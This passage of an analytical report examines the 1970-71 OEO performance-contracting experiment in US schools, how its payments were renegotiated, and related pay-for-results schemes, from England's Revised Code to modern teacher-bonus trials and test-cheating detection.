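OEO tried several complex corrections and decided that the uncorrected gains were no more biased than the corrected ones. GAO went further, writing that no known statistical procedure could reliably remove the bias. The economists Garfinkel and Gramlich disagreed in *A Statistical Analysis of the OEO Experiment in Educational Performance Contracting* (1973). They acknowledged the poor matching and the pretest errors but held that techniques existed for dealing with both. They concluded that the firms had not been capable of "any great improvement" in disadvantaged pupils' education.

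This disagreement is smaller than it looks. GAO wanted to determine reliably whether performance contracting was better than ordinary teaching, and with groups this unequal, a difference of 0.1 in either direction is very weak evidence. Garfinkel and Gramlich were ruling out only a large improvement, which requires much less precision.

### What happened in the control schools

OEO's contractors monitored the firms closely but paid little attention to the control schools. Nobody checked whether control teachers were teaching to the evaluation test or had changed their usual lessons. In one district, the control school had a special programme for weak pupils, so the comparison there was partly between two kinds of extra help.

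Control teachers earned nothing from higher scores, but some may have had another reason to raise them. Gary Saretsky, one of the critics Martz cites, wrote about a "John Henry effect" in the experiment, in which people work harder than usual because they know they might be replaced. The name comes from the railway worker of American legend who raced a steam drill. Such an effect is plausible here because teachers went on strike in four of the districts, and unions and school officials put heavy pressure on the programmes in four more. OEO suspected that unusually large or small gains in the control groups explained some of the odd local results, but it hadn't collected data on what a normal gain was in each place, so nobody could test the idea.

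Saretsky also argued that the experiment might have helped both groups, since both made gains. This argument is much weaker, because the control groups' average gain of 0.56 in reading was about what similar children had already been gaining.

Class time also differed. GAO gives daily hours for ten of the 18 districts. The control classes had more reading time in the first three grades in nine of the ten. They averaged about 89 minutes a day, and the firms' classes 58. Yet the firms' second- and third-graders, taken together, gained as much in reading as the control pupils.

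The firms got the same result with a third less teaching, but the extra half-hour may not have helped the controls much. GAO cites research suggesting that young children do worse in longer lessons because their eyes tire and their attention wanders. The same research suggests that longer lessons do help in grades seven to nine, but the reading classes in those grades were about equally long, at 52 minutes for the firms and 51 for the controls. The firms had no clear advantage there either.

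A district might still want to hire a firm that got the same gains for less money. OEO paid for an analysis of the cost of each unit of achievement but never got one, because several districts and firms did not supply the data. The figures it did get were easy to misread. In one district, elementary reading instruction cost $123.23 per pupil in the firm's programme and $118.88 in the control programme. Including overheads made the firm look cheaper, at $186.47 against $216.63, because the analysts had divided costs such as running the cafeteria according to hours of class time, and the control lessons were longer.

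### A late start

OEO gave firms two weeks to respond to its April 1970 advertisement. It picked the districts between May 26 and June 19, after giving them three days to fill in a questionnaire, and then settled the main contract terms at a one-day conference. Most schools were on holiday, so many teachers learned of the project only when they came back.

The firms weren't ready either. OEO had asked for companies with proven methods, but GAO found that none of the six had demonstrated the experience OEO originally required. One had not yet opened its first learning centre. The firms hired most of their teachers specially for the project and trained them for three days to two weeks, often without the materials they would use. In at least nine districts, some of the materials or equipment had not arrived when school began, and in one of these, teachers were "scrounging" from the district.

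Four of the firms later claimed that they had needed four months to get to where they should have been that September. They had an interest in blaming the delay, but the district project directors, who did not work for the firms, also reported that the rush had harmed the teaching. OEO accepted that poor conditions had reduced the firms' earnings, and later raised their pay for that reason, but it denied that the same conditions had affected the comparison with the control groups. GAO pointed out that both the pay and the comparison depended on what the pupils had learned. A strike or a missing set of books that lowered a firm's pay presumably also lowered its results in the evaluation.

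The testing conditions could also have favoured one group. OEO assumed that noise and bad behaviour affected both groups equally. But in one district, the firm's seventh-graders took the spring test 100 to a room, while the control pupils had excellent conditions. The monitor thought anyone comparing the scores should take this into account.

### Teachers on bonuses

OEO also tested whether the incentives might matter more than the firms or their methods. It arranged contracts with the teachers' associations in Mesa, Arizona, and Stockton, California, for about 600 pupils. The teachers kept their regular curriculum and salaries, and earned bonuses that depended on how well their pupils performed. Pupils could earn rewards too.

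Battelle, a research organisation that also analysed the main experiment, evaluated both projects. Martz quotes its description of the gains as "equally disappointing." Battelle found little or no evidence that the bonuses and rewards had helped. Stockton put the participating children together in special classes, as OEO wanted, while Mesa refused and left them in ordinary mixed classes. Neither arrangement worked noticeably better.

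Many of the teachers liked the scheme. In Stockton, 87.5 percent were interested in taking part in another one, and most of the elementary teachers who answered a questionnaire in Mesa thought the rewards motivated their pupils. Mesa's junior high teachers were generally negative. Teachers can see whether a class is keener, but it is much harder to judge whether it has learned more than it would have anyway, so their approval is weak evidence against the test results.

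These contracts avoided some of the problems of the main experiment, since the teachers did not have to set up a new programme or fight the local union. They were also a milder test of payment by results, because a teacher whose pupils made no progress lost a bonus but kept her salary, while a firm in the same position could lose most of its income.

### Evidence from other contracts

RAND studied eight projects in five cities, and four of the cities (Texarkana, Gary, Gilroy and Norfolk) were not among OEO's 18 districts. In Gilroy, California, the Westinghouse Learning Corporation taught about 100 Spanish-surnamed children in grades two to four. RAND found average gains of 0.6 of a grade in reading and 0.8 in mathematics, but the project had expected gains of two grades.

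That is far below the target, mostly because the target, twice an average child's yearly progress, was unrealistic. The control groups in OEO's second and third grades gained only 0.2 to 0.5 in reading and 0.4 to 0.5 in mathematics, so Gilroy's children may have done rather well. But Gilroy's programme was separate from OEO's and may have used different tests, so the comparison is only suggestive. Of the 53 Gilroy parents whose views RAND recorded, 48 approved of the programme.

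In Norfolk, where the test did not match the lessons, the contract did not produce the scores it was supposed to, but RAND found other advantages in the contractor's approach. It cost about 25 percent less than the district's other reading programmes under Title I, the federal scheme of aid for schools with poor pupils. The children also seemed happier and worked harder than those in regular classes. The district kept the teaching method and planned to use it in all its remedial reading classes.

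The most favourable figures come from Grand Rapids, Michigan, which was in both the OEO experiment and RAND's study. Martz summarises a 1972 dissertation by Joan Webster, who directed the project there. Webster found that two contractors' pupils in grades eight and nine gained slightly more than one grade in reading, about ten times as much as the control group. The difference in grades two and three was not significant.

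The tenfold advantage probably reflects a problem with the control group or its tests, because that group gained only about a tenth of a grade in a whole year, and children rarely learn so little, even in poor schools. Webster had also run the project she was evaluating. GAO's figures are evidence against such an advantage, since OEO's contractor in Grand Rapids earned 27 percent of its possible pay on the standardised tests, less than the average for all the districts.

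RAND's judgement was close to OEO's. Pincus and Pascal (1977) reviewed the case studies in *Education and Human Resources Research at Rand* and reported that performance contracting was usually no more effective than conventional schooling. Their finding adds to OEO's because most of the projects RAND studied were outside OEO's experiment and did not depend on its badly matched control groups.

### What one year can show

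The evidence is good enough to reject the firms' promise to raise poor children's progress to a grade or more a year. The average gain stayed at about 0.6 of a grade, and neither the mismatch nor the late start comes close to explaining the shortfall. OEO's overall average is unlikely to have hidden one excellent firm among five poor ones, because the firms all earned between 23 and 40 percent of their possible pay on the standardised tests, before adjustments.

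The experiment was too crude to detect a smaller benefit, such as an extra tenth or two of a grade each year, which would be well worth having for a child who is three grades behind. It was also short, a weakness that Haggart and colleagues warned about, and much of the year went on finding teachers, books and pupils. A firm in its third year, with trained staff and a cooperative district, might have done better, but OEO never funded a test of this.

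The main experiment also could not separate the effect of the payment terms from that of the teaching. The firms brought new staff, new materials and prizes for pupils, and the control schools had none of these. To isolate the payment terms, OEO would have needed a third group of classes in which the same firms taught in the same way for a fixed fee. The Center for Outcomes Based Contracting's *Proof Points* (2026) describes a recent evaluation of similar contracts that had the same problem. It found gains in three of four programmes but could not determine whether they came from the contracts or from the coaching provided with them. In 1971 the Mesa and Stockton bonuses were the closest thing to a separate test of incentives, and they provided no evidence that paying for results would work better without the firms.

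## Why were the contracts abandoned?

In February 1972 OEO announced that performance contracting had failed to improve poor children's achievement and that the agency was reducing its support. These results fit the timing of the decline better than the other possible reasons do. They also looked worse because OEO had promised so much. In July 1970, before the experiment began, *Washington Report* reported that the agency was hailing the contracts as a revolutionary step that could improve education for all children.

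Contracting spread after the Texarkana scandal of 1970. *Privatization Found To Fall Short of Billing* (Walsh, 1996) summarises a later study that put the number of districts at more than 200 by the 1971–72 school year, over twice as many as Hall and Stucker had counted in 1971. Time magazine gave a much lower figure, just over 30 cities, so the totals depend on what is being counted. But it also cited a poll in which two-thirds of school board members were interested in trying the idea.

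Schools also still had the money troubles that had made contracts attractive. Reason's *Trends* (1972) reported in March that voters in Portland, Oregon, had rejected a $6 million school tax three times, so the schools would cut 17 to 20 days from the year.

OEO's closure came too late to be the main cause. The government planned to stop funding the agency on June 30, 1973, more than a year after the announcement. The closure also removed the agency best placed to run a better trial, though the people who had launched the first one were already leaving. Its director, Donald Rumsfeld, left in December 1970, halfway through the experimental year, and two more directors had left by early 1973. GAO made no recommendations for future projects because OEO was about to close. OEO objected that the other agencies taking over its research could have used such recommendations.

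OEO lost interest because the results were poor. The contracts themselves also failed, because what OEO ended up paying the firms had little to do with what their pupils had learned.

### Promises that won contracts

On June 2, 1970, OEO asked 31 firms what gains they would guarantee and at what cost, and gave them eight days to answer. Twenty-three firms answered. OEO first ranked them on factors such as curriculum, staffing and experience, then compared their guarantees and prices for each grade level of gain.

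Choosing firms this way favours optimists. Suppose five firms could each raise pupils' reading by 0.8 of a grade in a year, but their honest estimates of that gain are 0.5, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.2. A buyer who picks the highest guarantee will hire the firm that promises 1.2, which is no better than the others and overestimated the most. Economists call this the *winner's curse*. A firm that exaggerates on purpose has the same advantage.

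OEO also wanted six different teaching methods at prices schools could afford, so the guarantee wasn't its only consideration. Still, GAO thought many of the later disputes arose because the firms had overstated their abilities.

The prospect of losing money should discourage a firm from promising too much. OEO weakened this discipline by paying most of the money first.

### Advances without bonds

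Each firm could draw up to 80 percent of its contract price in seven instalments during the school year. The six firms together received about $3.25 million. The contracts required each firm to buy a *repayment bond*, under which an outside guarantor would cover any advance the firm owed back but could not repay.

Only one firm obtained a bond. GAO attributed this to the firms' weak finances and uncertain final pay. OEO let the other five pledge company assets instead, but two of them, firms A and D, did not have enough. Firm A had an accumulated deficit of $42,283 when the experiment began, and its short-term debts were almost twice its short-term assets. Firm D had made less than $10,000 in eleven months from customers other than OEO.

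On the original terms, the six firms earned about $1.88 million from the standardised and interim tests together and would have had to return nearly $1.4 million. Firm A had received at least $370,000 but earned about $209,000, so it would have owed at least $161,000. OEO's auditors had warned in February 1971 that neither firm A nor firm D could guarantee repayment.

This put OEO in a weak position, because holding the firms to their contracts would mean pursuing some of them for money they might not have. GAO noted that the settlement talks with one firm had apparently raised its pay, which reduced the debt OEO could not collect. By 1973 the final and proposed payments to all six firms came to $3.10 million, only about $150,000 less than the advances. The firms as a group therefore had little to give back, though this doesn't prove that OEO chose the payments to match the advances.

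### New terms after the scores

Some changes to the contracts were hard to avoid. The districts had supplied too few pupils in 60 of the 108 grades, and in one district 24 percent of the firm's pupils were at or above grade level, although the contracts were for pupils who were behind. In June 1971 OEO proposed to pay an average fee for the empty places. It also proposed to waive the guaranteed minimum gain for the stronger pupils and pay for any gain they made.

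OEO withheld the payment scores while each firm decided whether to sign, and at first it withheld them even from its own negotiators. The firms signed between June and November, then saw that they had earned only a third of the possible pay on the standardised tests and asked for more.

Their main argument was that they had lost teaching time. Most of the contracts promised about 180 "class hours" in each subject, though some said "class periods." The firms complained that tests, assemblies, fire drills and short lessons had left them with less. Two of them had raised this before the end of the school year, and OEO had replied that the lost time was too small to matter. Once the scores were out, it changed its mind and adjusted every pupil's gain by a formula:

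adjusted gain = (enrollment days ÷ average days attended) × (expected minutes per class ÷ actual minutes) × measured gain

GAO works through the case of an imaginary pupil who gained 0.9 of a grade under a contract with a minimum of 1.0, so that the firm earned nothing. His district had 40-minute classes, and its pupils attended for an average of 134 days out of 165. The adjusted gain was:

165/134 × 60/40 × 0.9 = 1.7

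The firm now earned $138.75, made up of $81 for reaching the minimum and $57.75 for the seven tenths of a grade above it. Nearly half of the 1.7 grades was credit for what the pupil might have learned in lessons he never had.

The formula assumes that learning rises in exact proportion to class time. GAO knew of no educational research to support this. The experiment also gave reason to doubt it, because the control classes in the lower grades had longer reading lessons but did not make larger gains.

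The formula also compensated firms that had lost no time. OEO ignored the first ten days of school, so it counted at most 155 days of attendance, and it counted at most 50 minutes of any class. Even for a district with perfect attendance and full 60-minute classes, the formula would have multiplied gains by 165/155 × 60/50, or about 1.28. A gain of 0.8 would have become 1.0 and earned the firm $81.

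Ordinary absences also raised the firms' pay, although under the contracts the firms were supposed to bear the risk of absences. If children stayed at home because a firm's lessons were dull, the formula gave the firm a larger adjustment. In all, the adjustment increased the firms' earnings from the standardised tests by 78 percent, or about $845,000.

### Full price in the Bronx

GAO's figures for firm B show how much the final payments could differ from the original terms. The first column includes the firm's pay for the interim tests.

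| District | Earned on pupils' results | After lost-time adjustment | Final payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacksonville | $132,186 | $171,675 | $191,050 |
| Hammond | $130,648 | $217,847 | $226,551 |
| Bronx | $121,979 | $180,758 | $288,000 |
| Total | $384,813 | $570,280 | $705,601 |

The final payments for Jacksonville and Hammond include some reimbursement for preparing and giving the interim tests. In the Bronx, OEO stopped paying by results and instead reimbursed Firm B's costs, up to the full contract price of $288,000. This made the Bronx the district where Firm B received the most money, although its pupils' results had earned it less there than in the other two. Its total payment across the three districts rose from 45 percent of the maximum price to 82 percent.

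OEO made a similar settlement for three grades in another district. It reasoned that the contracts had assumed schools would be calm enough for the firms to teach, and that strikes, hostile staff and disruption had made teaching impossible. The contracts provided for strikes of 30 days or more but offered the firms nothing for shorter ones. OEO decided that fairness required it to disregard such clauses.

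Hannaway (1999), in *Contracting as a Mechanism for Managing Education Services*, argues that every contract is incomplete because nobody can foresee everything that might happen, which leaves the two sides to dispute who should bear the cost of unforeseen events. OEO had some reason to bear that cost here, since its own haste had caused many of the problems. But a district hires a firm on these terms to shift the risk of failure, and most of that risk returns to the district if it pays for every strike, absence and short lesson. GAO concluded that the final payments to the three firms that had settled "bore little, if any, relationship" to their pupils' achievement.

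Many of these settlements were still under negotiation a year after OEO changed its mind in February 1972, so they can't have caused the change. But they help explain why neither side would have wanted to repeat the exercise.

### What the unions objected to

Albert Shanker feared rigged results, but he also had objections that would apply even if the results were honest. In the Shanker Institute column, he argued that guaranteeing success in something as complex as teaching is deceptive. Doctors do not guarantee cures and lawyers do not guarantee verdicts, and he thought the government was paying for guarantees in education that it would condemn as quackery in medicine.

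This is a good argument against the firms' sales talk but a weaker one against paying by results. A lawyer can charge a fee only if she wins, without telling her client that she is sure to win. A school district could likewise use a target to set a firm's pay without treating it as a forecast. But OEO chose firms partly on what they guaranteed, and the pupils' average gain of about 0.6 of a grade supported Shanker.

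He also said that firms were overselling teaching machines that weren't ready, and that parents had a right to know their children were helping to develop them. Later evidence supports his criticism of the machines. The Michigan educators Martz interviewed found that mechanical failures made computers and teaching machines of little use for reading lessons.

Shanker's third worry was that a boy who won a radio in his reading class might stop trying in mathematics, where the teacher had no prizes to give. Shanker admitted he didn't know whether this would happen. OEO had planned to look at pupils' grades in other subjects, which might have answered the question, but it dropped most of that work during the year.

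His last objection was political. He believed the Nixon administration was offering districts a "super-market" of commercial programmes to avoid giving the districts more money. Test results could not have shown whether he was right, and someone who agreed with him would have opposed even a successful contract.

The opposition made the experiment harder to run. Besides the strikes, some parents refused to let their children take part or asked to withdraw them. Five districts threatened to end their contracts because of conflicts with the firms or alleged breaches, and at least two more threatened to withdraw because the firms had not met their expectations. Teachers were divided. The American Federation of Teachers strongly opposed the contracts, while the larger National Education Association warned of pitfalls and urged its local groups to help set the terms.

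Richards and colleagues blame much of the turmoil on excluding teachers' organisations from planning the contracts. That plausibly explains the hostility but not the scores, because the results were just as disappointing in Mesa and Stockton, where the teachers' associations were themselves the contractors.

### The courts and Gary

Hall and Stucker had expected legal challenges and community opinion to help decide the future of contracting. One legal worry was segregation, because the contracts put low-scoring children in separate classes and a federal judge had struck down ability grouping in Washington, D.C.'s schools in 1967. Some parents and officials complained that the contractors' classes were bringing segregation back.

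The Texarkana school board withheld $30,000 from Dorsett after the scandal, and Dorsett sued. In March 1973 the court ruled for the firm because nothing in the contract prohibited teaching to the test, a defence that most people had found scandalous. Contracting was already in decline by then, and a district could have avoided the problem by adding a clause against it. Texarkana had replaced Dorsett after the first year and continued the programme.

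The Gary contract divided the city from the start. According to *Reading', Riting', and Rithmetic, Inc. Part 1*, a Black Journal television report on Banneker school, the Black-controlled school board hired Behavioral Research Laboratories because ordinary schooling was badly failing the school's 698 pupils. Parents argued fiercely about the decision, and the teachers' union was unhappy with it.

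After the first year, Gary's schools announced that nearly 73 percent of the pupils had reached or passed the national norm in reading, mathematics or both. But the company might still have to refund the fees for the other pupils, more than a quarter of the total, who were below the norm in both subjects. Reason put the price of the four-year contract at $2.6 million. If the fees were spread evenly and a quarter of the pupils stayed below the norm, the company would have owed roughly half a million dollars.

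Gary ended the contract during its third year, before the refunds were due, so nobody found out whether the company could have honoured the guarantee in full.

### Michigan carries on

OEO's announcement did not persuade everyone. John Porter, Michigan's superintendent of education, called his state's experience with the contracts impressive, and his department set aside $500,000 for six projects in 1972–73.

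The evidence behind his enthusiasm was mixed. Of the educators Martz interviewed in Michigan, 18 percent said that pupils had gained a grade or more in reading in a year, and another 40 percent reported "some successes." These were opinions from people who worked on the projects, yet about two in five reported neither. Many of them valued the programmes for other reasons, such as better behaviour and more initiative among pupils who had been failing.

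As the projects went on, local teachers and principals took over much of the important work. The state also began paying contractors for services instead of results, and Martz reports that performance incentives then quickly lost popularity. He thought the reading programmes and the use of rewards still deserved attention. Schools could buy most of the teaching materials on the open market, so they did not need a performance contract to use them.

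This was partly how the plan was meant to work, since Leon Lessinger had wanted districts to take over successful programmes from the contractors. RAND found that the contracts helped bring about change, though they raised new problems about who was in charge. But Lessinger had expected payment by results to show which programmes were worth keeping, whereas Norfolk kept its contractor's method despite poor scores.

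### Haste and the idea itself

The contractors thought the experiment had judged them unfairly. Four of the six firms told OEO that parts of it were "so poorly conceived and conducted" that educators should seriously question its conclusions. Two firms told GAO that they had suffered heavy losses and damage to their reputations that the payment adjustments had not made up for. Roger Sullivan, president of Behavioral Research Laboratories, which had not taken part, protested that the results of OEO's contractors were not evidence of how other firms had performed.

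They had a case, because OEO's haste had harmed the teaching and the testing. With more time, OEO could also have defined a class hour and checked the firms' finances properly. But the firms had agreed to start in September and had named their own guarantees, and GAO found no evidence that they had misunderstood most of the terms. RAND's findings were equally discouraging and came mostly from contracts outside the experiment, so Sullivan's objection is not enough to defend performance contracting.

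More time would not have solved every problem. A buyer who chooses firms by their promises will still tend to pick those that promise too much, and a longer contract leaves more time for unforeseen events. Financing is also difficult under any such contract, because a firm must pay its teachers for months before the final test shows whether it has earned anything. A small firm therefore needs an advance. If it fails and can't repay the advance, the district has paid for teaching whether or not the children learned. A district can require a repayment bond, but this excludes firms that can't get one. If OEO had enforced its own bond rule, it would have had one firm instead of six.

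## Have other schemes that paid for results gone the same way?

England paid its elementary schools by results for 35 years, starting in 1862. Each year a government inspector examined the children in reading, writing and arithmetic, and up to two-thirds of a school's main grant depended on how many passed. Robert Lowe, the minister behind the plan, promised the public "a definite, clear, and precise test" of what it got for its money (Rapple, 1994, *Payment by Results*).

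### England's Revised Code

*Committee of Council on Education* (Gillard, 2016) reprints the rules, known as the Revised Code. A school received four shillings a year for each pupil in average attendance. It could claim another eight shillings for every child over six who had attended more than 200 morning or afternoon sessions. These children were examined in three subjects, and the school lost 2s. 8d. of the eight shillings for each subject a child failed. A school with 100 such pupils could earn £60, of which £40 depended on the examination. Ten failures in arithmetic would cost it £1 6s. 8d. Many managers paid their teacher a small salary plus a share of the grant, so the teacher often bore part of that loss.

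OEO's contracts paid for gains, whereas the Code paid for reaching one of six levels, called standards. A child could not take the same standard twice or drop to a lower one, so a teacher had nothing to gain from a low starting score. But a pass earned the same at every standard, and children were more likely to fail the higher ones, so many teachers entered children below their real ability. Failure was also worse than absence, because an absent child earned nothing that day but could try the same standard the next year. This may be why some schools allegedly told slow pupils to stay at home. Other schools wanted every likely pass, and one inspector reported in 1865 that children with scarlet fever had come to him with bandaged throats and peeling skin.

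The poet Matthew Arnold, who worked as a school inspector, explained how a child could pass without learning much. At the start of the year the teacher chose one short reading book, in some cases with fewer than fifty pages of prose, and the class read it over and over until the inspector came. The Code called for a paragraph from a book used in the school, so the child read fluently from a page he half knew by heart. In the third standard, the writing test was a sentence dictated from the same paragraph. Only the sixth standard required an unseen passage, such as a paragraph from a newspaper, and about 4 percent of the pupils Arnold examined in 1869 took it.

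Arnold thought the failure rates fitted this account. His 1869 report, printed with his *General Report for the Year 1867*, put them at 6 percent in reading, 7.7 percent in writing and 20 percent in arithmetic, and he pointed out that the subjects with higher failure rates were also harder to teach by rote. They may also have been harder to teach properly, so the figures are weak evidence for the account.

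He was not a neutral witness either, since he had attacked the plan in print before it began. In 1867 he cited a rise in failures, from 11.9 to 13 percent, as a sign that teaching was getting worse. When failures had fallen to 11.3 percent two years later, he argued that many of the passes were illusory. He could have been right both times, but by this reasoning no pass rate would have counted in the Code's favour.

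The other inspectors' reports are more convincing because some of these inspectors ran small experiments. One told fluent readers to close their books and keep going, and they continued reciting the text. Others asked children to read backwards. Arnold expected that if an inspector brought a new book and refused the grant for every child who could not read it, the managers would appeal to the wording of the Code. Dorsett later made a similar appeal to the wording of its contract in Texarkana.

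Teachers also copied down the inspector's arithmetic questions and sent them to friends in schools he had not yet visited. One of these teachers wrote decades later that they had considered this quite fair. In 1879 an inspector also caught pupils copying in 46 of the 210 departments he visited.

The Code also did some good. Because every pass paid the same, teachers gave more attention to younger and slower children, whom many had ignored. Rapple thinks that accuracy in basic sums probably improved. The weakest pupils, who were unlikely to pass, still got little help. One of Arnold's colleagues judged that the Code had improved the worst schools, harmed the great majority and hardly affected the best. Arnold doubted even the improvement in the worst schools, whose main trouble was that children came irregularly and left early.

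Officials first responded by paying schools extra, from 1867, for subjects such as geography and history, which many had dropped. Schools resumed teaching them, but Arnold met children who could recite England's area in square miles and had never heard of Paris. In 1875 officials stopped schools from keeping eligible pupils out of the examination without a good reason. In 1882 they added a merit grant for better answers, because until then a bare pass had earned as much as an excellent one.

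A revision in 1871 abolished the easiest standard. In Arnold's *General Report for the Year 1871*, the failure rate rises from 11.31 to 18.81 percent, and his later reports show it falling to 14.51 percent by 1873–74. Teachers may have been learning to beat the new examination as they had the old one. But Arnold had also moved to a different district, and part of the fall may be recovery from the disruption of the revision, which had forced teachers to enter children at short notice for standards they had not prepared for.

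Arnold wanted to keep the examination, which he considered a useful stimulus. He proposed cutting the examination grant from eight shillings to six and adding three shillings that an inspector could award for intelligent teaching. That would have reduced the examination's share of the grant from two-thirds to a little under half. In 1890, after a royal commission had heard much criticism of the system, officials went further than Arnold had proposed. They replaced the separate payments for the three subjects with a single grant of either 12s. 6d. or 14s., at the inspector's discretion, and let him examine as few as a third of the pupils. From 1895 good schools could have unannounced visits instead of the annual examination, and the last parts of the system ended in 1897.

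The English scheme lasted far longer than the American contracts, even though inspectors had reported rote learning and trickery from its first years. This may be partly because it saved money at first. The government's annual grant fell from £813,441 in 1861 to £636,806 in 1865 while attendance rose. Schools that depended on the grant also could not leave the scheme the way an American district could end its contract.

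### Detecting cheating in Chicago

An inspector could expose one kind of false pass by asking a child to shut the book, but only one child at a time. By the 1990s, computers stored every pupil's answer to every question, and two economists used those records to look for cheating across a city.

Jacob and Levitt (2003), in *Rotten Apples*, studied Chicago pupils in grades three to eight from 1993 to 2000. They reasoned that when a teacher fills in the right answers for a class, scores leap that year, but the children have learned nothing extra and the gain disappears the next year. For each class they therefore ranked the average gain against all other classes in the same grade and subject, from 0 for the smallest to 1 for the largest, and did the same for those pupils' gain a year later. Then they calculated:

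(rank of this year's gain)² + (1 − rank of next year's gain)²

A class that ranks 0.95 this year and 0.10 the next gets 1.71. A class with an excellent teacher might rank 0.95 and then 0.60, which gives 1.06.

The second step was to examine the answers themselves. Using each pupil's past scores and background, they estimated how likely the pupil was to give each possible answer to each question. They then looked for four oddities:

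- a block of identical answers, from many pupils on consecutive questions, that was very unlikely to arise by chance
- unusually similar answers across the whole test
- strong agreement on a few questions but not on the rest
- pupils who missed easy questions and got hard ones right

Odd answers and vanishing gains could each have an innocent explanation. A class may answer alike, for example, because its teacher stressed certain topics. But the two were almost unrelated in ordinary classes, and vanishing gains became sharply more common among the classes with the oddest answers. Jacob and Levitt attributed that excess to cheating, and estimated that teachers or administrators cheated seriously in at least 4 to 5 percent of classrooms each year.

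Cheating increased with the incentive to cheat. After new leaders raised the stakes of the tests in 1996, cheating rose sharply in low-achieving classes, where the pressure was greatest, but not in others. It was also less common in classes with many pupils whose scores did not count officially.

In spring 2002 the school system let the two economists test their method (Jacob and Levitt 2002, *Catching Cheating Teachers*). They chose about 120 classrooms to take a different version of the test three to four weeks after the first, this time supervised by specially trained staff. They picked some classes for suspicious answers, with or without large gains, and four because of anonymous accusations. For comparison, they included classes with large gains and normal answers, and others picked at random.

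Scores in the suspected classes fell sharply. The classes with large gains and normal answers kept almost all of their gains, so the method could distinguish cheating from very good teaching. The school system investigated 29 classrooms. It later fired six teachers and reprimanded three principals, according to the Chicago Maroon, a student newspaper.

This method mostly catches crude cheating. It would probably miss a teacher who gave pupils a few extra minutes, and it missed many moderate cases when Jacob and Levitt tested it on answer sheets they had altered themselves. The true share was therefore higher than 5 percent, though the estimate also suggests that most classrooms had no cheating of this kind. Cheating was much worse in Atlanta, where state investigators reported in 2011 that they had found it in 44 of the 56 schools they examined. Their investigation followed a check of answer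 sheets that had found large numbers of wrong answers erased and replaced with right ones.

### Two tests in Texas

When a teacher drills pupils on the format of a test, the pupils don't give strange answers that would reveal it. Detecting the drilling requires comparing their scores with their scores on a second test, which OEO seems never to have done.

In Texas, scores on the state test affected pupils' graduation, schools' ratings and some teachers' pay. In *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?*, Klein, Hamilton and colleagues (2000) compared results on that test with results on a national test that carried no rewards or penalties. To put the two on a common scale, they expressed gains in *standard deviations*, a measure of how widely pupils' scores spread around the average. For comparison, pupils in small classes in a Tennessee experiment outscored those in large ones by about 0.25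 of a standard deviation in third-grade reading.

Between 1994 and 1998, fourth-grade reading scores in Texas rose by 0.31 to 0.49 standard deviations on the state test, depending on the pupils' ethnic group, but by only 0.13 to 0.15 on the national test. If the national test was accurate, somewhat over half of the state gain was specific to the state test. In fourth-grade mathematics, Texas's national scores rose by 0.25 to 0.43, clearly more than in the rest of the country, but the gains on the state test were still much larger.

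Klein and colleagues suspected that narrow test preparation was the cause, but acknowledged that they had not shown this. Texas published the questions after each test and wrote new ones every year, but the new questions looked much like the old ones.

*RAND versus RAND*, in Education Next, replied that scores should rise more on a test that matches the state's curriculum than on a general one. This is reasonable, because if Texas teaches a topic that the national test barely covers, the state test will measure real learning that the national test misses. The objection is more persuasive for mathematics than for reading, though, since a child who has become a much better reader should do better on almost any reading test.

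In a second part of the study, Klein and colleagues gave other tests to about 2,000 pupils in 20 schools. A school's average on the state test was almost unrelated to its average on the other tests. Education Next objected to this part too, arguing that 20 schools from one area were too few to generalise from and that state scores across all Texas schools showed the usual link with poverty. Klein and colleagues had themselves warned against generalising from this sample, so the comparison of statewide gains is the better evidence.

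### Trials of teacher bonuses

Chicago and Texas show that stakes can make scores less trustworthy, but not what pupils would have learned without the stakes. Randomised trials can show this because researchers choose at random which schools get the incentive.

*Teacher Incentives* (Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer, 2010) reports on a trial in 100 Kenyan primary schools, half of which were randomly assigned to a two-year prize scheme. Teachers won prizes worth 21 to 43 percent of a month's salary if their school did well on the government's district examinations. The formula penalised schools for pupils who did not take them. More pupils took the examinations, and scores on them rose by about 0.14 standard deviations, but there was no clear gain on a separate test with no prizes attached. Teachers came to school no more often and set no more homework than before, but they held more test-preparation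 sessions.

*Teacher Performance Pay* (Muralidharan and Sundararaman, 2011) reports much better results from the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh. The study compared 200 schools where teachers could earn bonuses with 100 where they could not. The bonus was 500 rupees for each percentage point by which pupils' average score rose beyond the first five. After two years, pupils in the bonus schools were ahead by 0.27 standard deviations in mathematics and 0.17 in language. They also did better in science and social studies, for which teachers earned no bonus, and on both routine questions and ones that tested understanding. Coaching for the paid tests would not easily produce such broad gains.

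Unlike OEO's contracts, the Indian formula also had no threshold at which pay jumped. A teacher whose class just passed the five-point mark earned almost no bonus, and each further point added the same amount.

American teachers have responded less. *Teacher Pay for Performance* (Springer et al., 2010) describes a three-year experiment in Nashville that offered randomly chosen mathematics teachers bonuses of up to $15,000 a year. The offer had no overall effect on their pupils' scores. The teachers' bonuses in Mesa and Stockton had been equally disappointing forty years earlier.

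### Pay for percentile

Most of these schemes had to use similar tests each year, because otherwise nobody could tell whether a higher score meant more learning or an easier test. That similarity makes coaching profitable. The economists Barlevy and Neal (2012) proposed a way around this problem in *Pay for Percentile*.

Their scheme compares each pupil with pupils elsewhere who started the year at the same level. If a girl has nine such matches and outscores seven of them on the summer test, her result is 7/9, or about 0.78. The teacher's score is the class average of these results, and the bonus rises with it. If the test is unusually hard, all ten children score lower, but their order may stay the same. Because the scheme uses only the order, examiners can change the questions and format every year, which leaves teachers little to coach for except the subject.

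This also removes most of the false gains from regression to the mean, because all ten children started with the same low score and are likely to rebound by similar amounts. It does not stop a teacher from giving pupils the answers. It also cannot show whether children in general are learning more, because whenever one pupil moves up the ranking, another moves down.

*Recruitment, Effort, and Retention Effects of Performance Contracts for Civil Servants* (Leaver, Ozier and colleagues, 2021) describes a trial of one such scheme for teachers in Rwanda. Half of a teacher's rating depended on pupils' learning, measured by percentile, and half on the teacher's attendance, lesson preparation and classroom conduct. The top fifth of teachers on the performance contract received a bonus of about 15 percent of annual salary. Teachers on the alternative contract all received a smaller fixed sum, so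 that the two groups cost about the same. This let the researchers separate the effect of the incentive from that of extra money.

The researchers also randomised twice. They first randomly assigned the kind of contract advertised in each local job market. After schools had hired their new teachers, they randomly assigned the contract each school would actually use. Some teachers who had applied for fixed pay therefore worked for bonuses, and vice versa. By the second year, working under the bonus contract raised pupils' learning by 0.16 standard deviations, or 0.20 including the effect of differences in who applied. Teachers on the bonus contract were also present more often.

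These results come from the same tests that helped set the bonuses, so the trial has no separate check like the one in Kenya. The researchers had to rely on the tests being new and secure.

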